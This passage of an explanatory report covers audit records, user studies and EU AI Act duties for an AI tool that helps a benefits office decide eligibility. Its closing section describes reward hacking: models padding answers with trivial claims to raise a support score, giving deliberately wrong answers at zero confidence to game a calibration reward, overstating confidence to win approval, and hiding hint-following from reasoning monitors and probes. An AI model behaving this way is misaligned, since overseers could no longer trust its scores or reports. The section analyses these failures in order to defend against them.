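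Operators need to see anything that could overturn the answer without having to click, because many people never open a source or a details panel. The 92% confidence score can stay in the panel, because it came from the same model that overlooked the empty field, and because Lin and colleagues consider a single score too coarse for an answer that took several steps.

Some items have to move between layers. The model version normally matters only to an auditor, but after the office switches to a new version, the accuracy figure still describes the old one. The screen should label the new version as untested until someone repeats the test.

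### Records for auditors

A log of answers can't show how accurate a tool is unless someone also records which answers were right. Counting successful appeals would give a distorted figure, because people who were wrongly approved have little reason to appeal. The office therefore needs a person to recheck a random sample of cases, including undisputed approvals.

Lucas and colleagues built LLM-FACETS for auditors who can't program. In one example, a compliance officer at a healthcare organization has to certify that a chatbot for sorting patients doesn't invent medical information. She uploads a file of patients' questions and the chatbot's replies. A language model acting as a judge splits each reply into claims and checks them against the clinic's protocol. She can then export the scores, the settings and the judge's written reasons so another auditor can examine how she reached her conclusion.

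The tool encourages auditors to use at least two measures of the same property and flags pairs that disagree. It can also have several models judge the same reply. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Another example in the paper shows how easily people can misread a score. The tool's support score is the share of claims that the passages support, so 0.6 means they support three claims out of five. But the paper's explanation says that three of the five are *unsupported*. Displaying "3 of 5 claims supported" would prevent that mistake.

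Audit records also create a privacy problem. The log for case 4471 contains the applicant's income and address, and an outside judge model would receive whatever text the auditor sends it. LLM-FACETS can replace names, places and phone numbers with placeholders before the text leaves the office, but some details have to stay, such as the applicant's income when the judge is checking a claim about it.

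Lucas and colleagues verified that their software calculates standard text-comparison scores correctly, but they haven't tested it with compliance officers or experts in other fields. It is therefore unknown whether auditors who use it find more real problems.

### Small studies with professionals

Barbu and colleagues compared their assistant with a dashboard that used charts and sliders to explain the same classifier. They recruited ten people but excluded five because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other dishonest participation. Most of the remaining five were students in health fields.

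Five participants had to name the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the assistant, four of the five named the factor for that patient. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across patients, which the dashboard showed next to the individual result. The two interfaces used different patients, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. A benefits display could cause the same confusion if it put the tool's overall accuracy next to one applicant's result without a clear label.

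One participant also mistook the language model that ran the chat for the classifier that made the predictions. Someone who makes that mistake can't judge how reliable a prediction is, so the record should name the program responsible for each step.

Barbu and colleagues interviewed three of the participants, and all three wanted the assistant and the dashboard combined in one tool. Even if the three had been chosen at random, this result would be consistent with only 29% of all users wanting that. The study tested whether people could find information, not whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

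In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) first interviewed five professionals who make or recommend business decisions. Some complained about long outputs, hidden assumptions and citations that pointed to a whole report. One wanted the tool to "show me exactly where, which table and which data point."

Chang and colleagues then built a system that splits a decision into steps, such as the goal, the assumptions, the options and their consequences. The user can edit each step before the model writes the next one. Software searches the report for evidence for and against each assumption and switches off any with too little support. Only active assumptions feed into later steps, but the user can switch the others back on. In the rent case, a system like this could list "She receives no other housing benefit" as an assumption without evidence, and the clerk could correct it before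 the model reached a conclusion. Editing a step changes what the model writes next, unlike editing a summary of a hidden reasoning trace.

Thirteen people tried Criticality on one task and ChatGPT 5 Pro on another. Raters who didn't know which tool each person had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better. But eligibility questions have right answers, and a person can write a good rationale for a wrong one. The comparison also can't show whether the improvement came from editing, the evidence links or the step-by-step structure. The result justifies a larger trial using cases with known correct outcomes.

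### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make parts of this record compulsory for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists as high-risk systems intended to help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. In an EU country, the rent-supplement tool would probably qualify. A general chatbot that a clerk consults on her own initiative might not, because the classification depends on the system's intended use.

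The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, from the deployer, here the benefits office. *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately." The system must also come with clear and comprehensive instructions, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. In the 2024 text, these instructions cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, the arrangements for human oversight and any features that help explain its output.

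Article 13 covers the information the office must receive. A provider could put all of it in a manual, and the article doesn't specifically require a source or a confidence score beside each answer.

Article 14, on human oversight, is closer to the clerk's situation. The 2024 text requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the office has to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who has the right to override the tool but no time to open a case file could do little to oversee it.

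High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and these logs must be kept for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. An office that expects longer disputes would need to keep them longer. The Act doesn't specify a record as detailed as the one for case 4471, so the office should ask the provider whether its logs include the passages and tool results behind each answer. Before first use, a public office must assess the system's effects on people's rights. Taylor Wessing says this assessment must describe the intended use, the people affected, the human oversight and how to complain.

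These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

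### Why providers show less

Providers have a serious reason to hide raw reasoning traces, because a competitor could train its own model on them and copy abilities that were expensive to develop. But the record for case 4471 contains no raw trace, and its searches, passages and tool results would reveal little about how the model reasons. An auditor who needs the trace could see it under a confidentiality agreement.

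Revealing hidden instructions may expose business secrets or help people get around safety rules. A provider could instead publish a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the instructions and that changes whenever they do. If the tool's errors became more common in September, an auditor could check whether the instructions changed then. The fingerprint wouldn't show what had changed, so the auditor would still have to ask the provider.

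Another objection is that checking every claim would add to waits that can already be long. In an example from Chang and colleagues, ChatGPT 5 Pro took about five minutes to answer. But saving the searches and tool results takes almost no time, because the software already has them, and the office can run slower checks, such as deletion tests, overnight on a sample of answers.

Too much information can also tire people. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested an AI system that pointed out possible flaws in people's reasoning about house prices. The system reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary AI advice but demanded more mental effort. That is a good reason to keep the clerk's screen short, but the details should still be saved, since an auditor can read them later without slowing the clerk down.

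### When the score becomes the target

If developers train or choose a system by its score, the score can improve without the answers getting better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

Trivial claims can inflate the support score, much as trivial citations can inflate precision. In an example from Lucas and colleagues, a developer keeps adjusting a tool until the score passes a target such as 0.85. Suppose an answer starts with three supported claims out of five, and the model adds $k$ trivial claims copied from the rules:

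$$\text{support score} = \frac{3 + k}{5 + k}$$

With nine added claims, the score is 12/14, or 0.86, although the answer still contains both unsupported claims. If training rewards this ratio, it will favor padded answers, even if nobody plans it. Lucas and colleagues also note that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, which adds to the incentive. A display that lists the four conditions for the rent supplement is harder to inflate, because extra sentences don't add conditions.

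Training a model only to state accurate confidence can reward it for deliberate mistakes. Suppose the reward were only $-(c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a chance $p$ of being right and states $c = p$ gets an average reward of $-p(1 - p)$, which is −0.25 at $p = 0.5$. It could get the maximum reward, 0, by giving an answer it has learned is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Wang and colleagues removed this loophole by adding $z$ to the reward. An honest attempt then gets $p^2$ on average, which is never worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

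Training a model to win users' approval could instead teach it to state high confidence every time, because a display of high confidence made answers seem more accurate in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

Displayed reasoning and internal readings can both become misleading when developers train against them. If developers penalize reasoning traces that mention a user's hint, the model may stop mentioning hints but keep following them. If they train a model until a probe gives the reading they want, training may change the activations the probe reads without removing the behavior it was supposed to detect.

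The office can protect itself by keeping its test questions from the vendor, replacing them regularly and having people recheck a random sample of real cases. If the tool's support score rises from 60% to 90% but the tool still gets only 41 of 50 test cases right, the clerks have no reason to check its answers less often.
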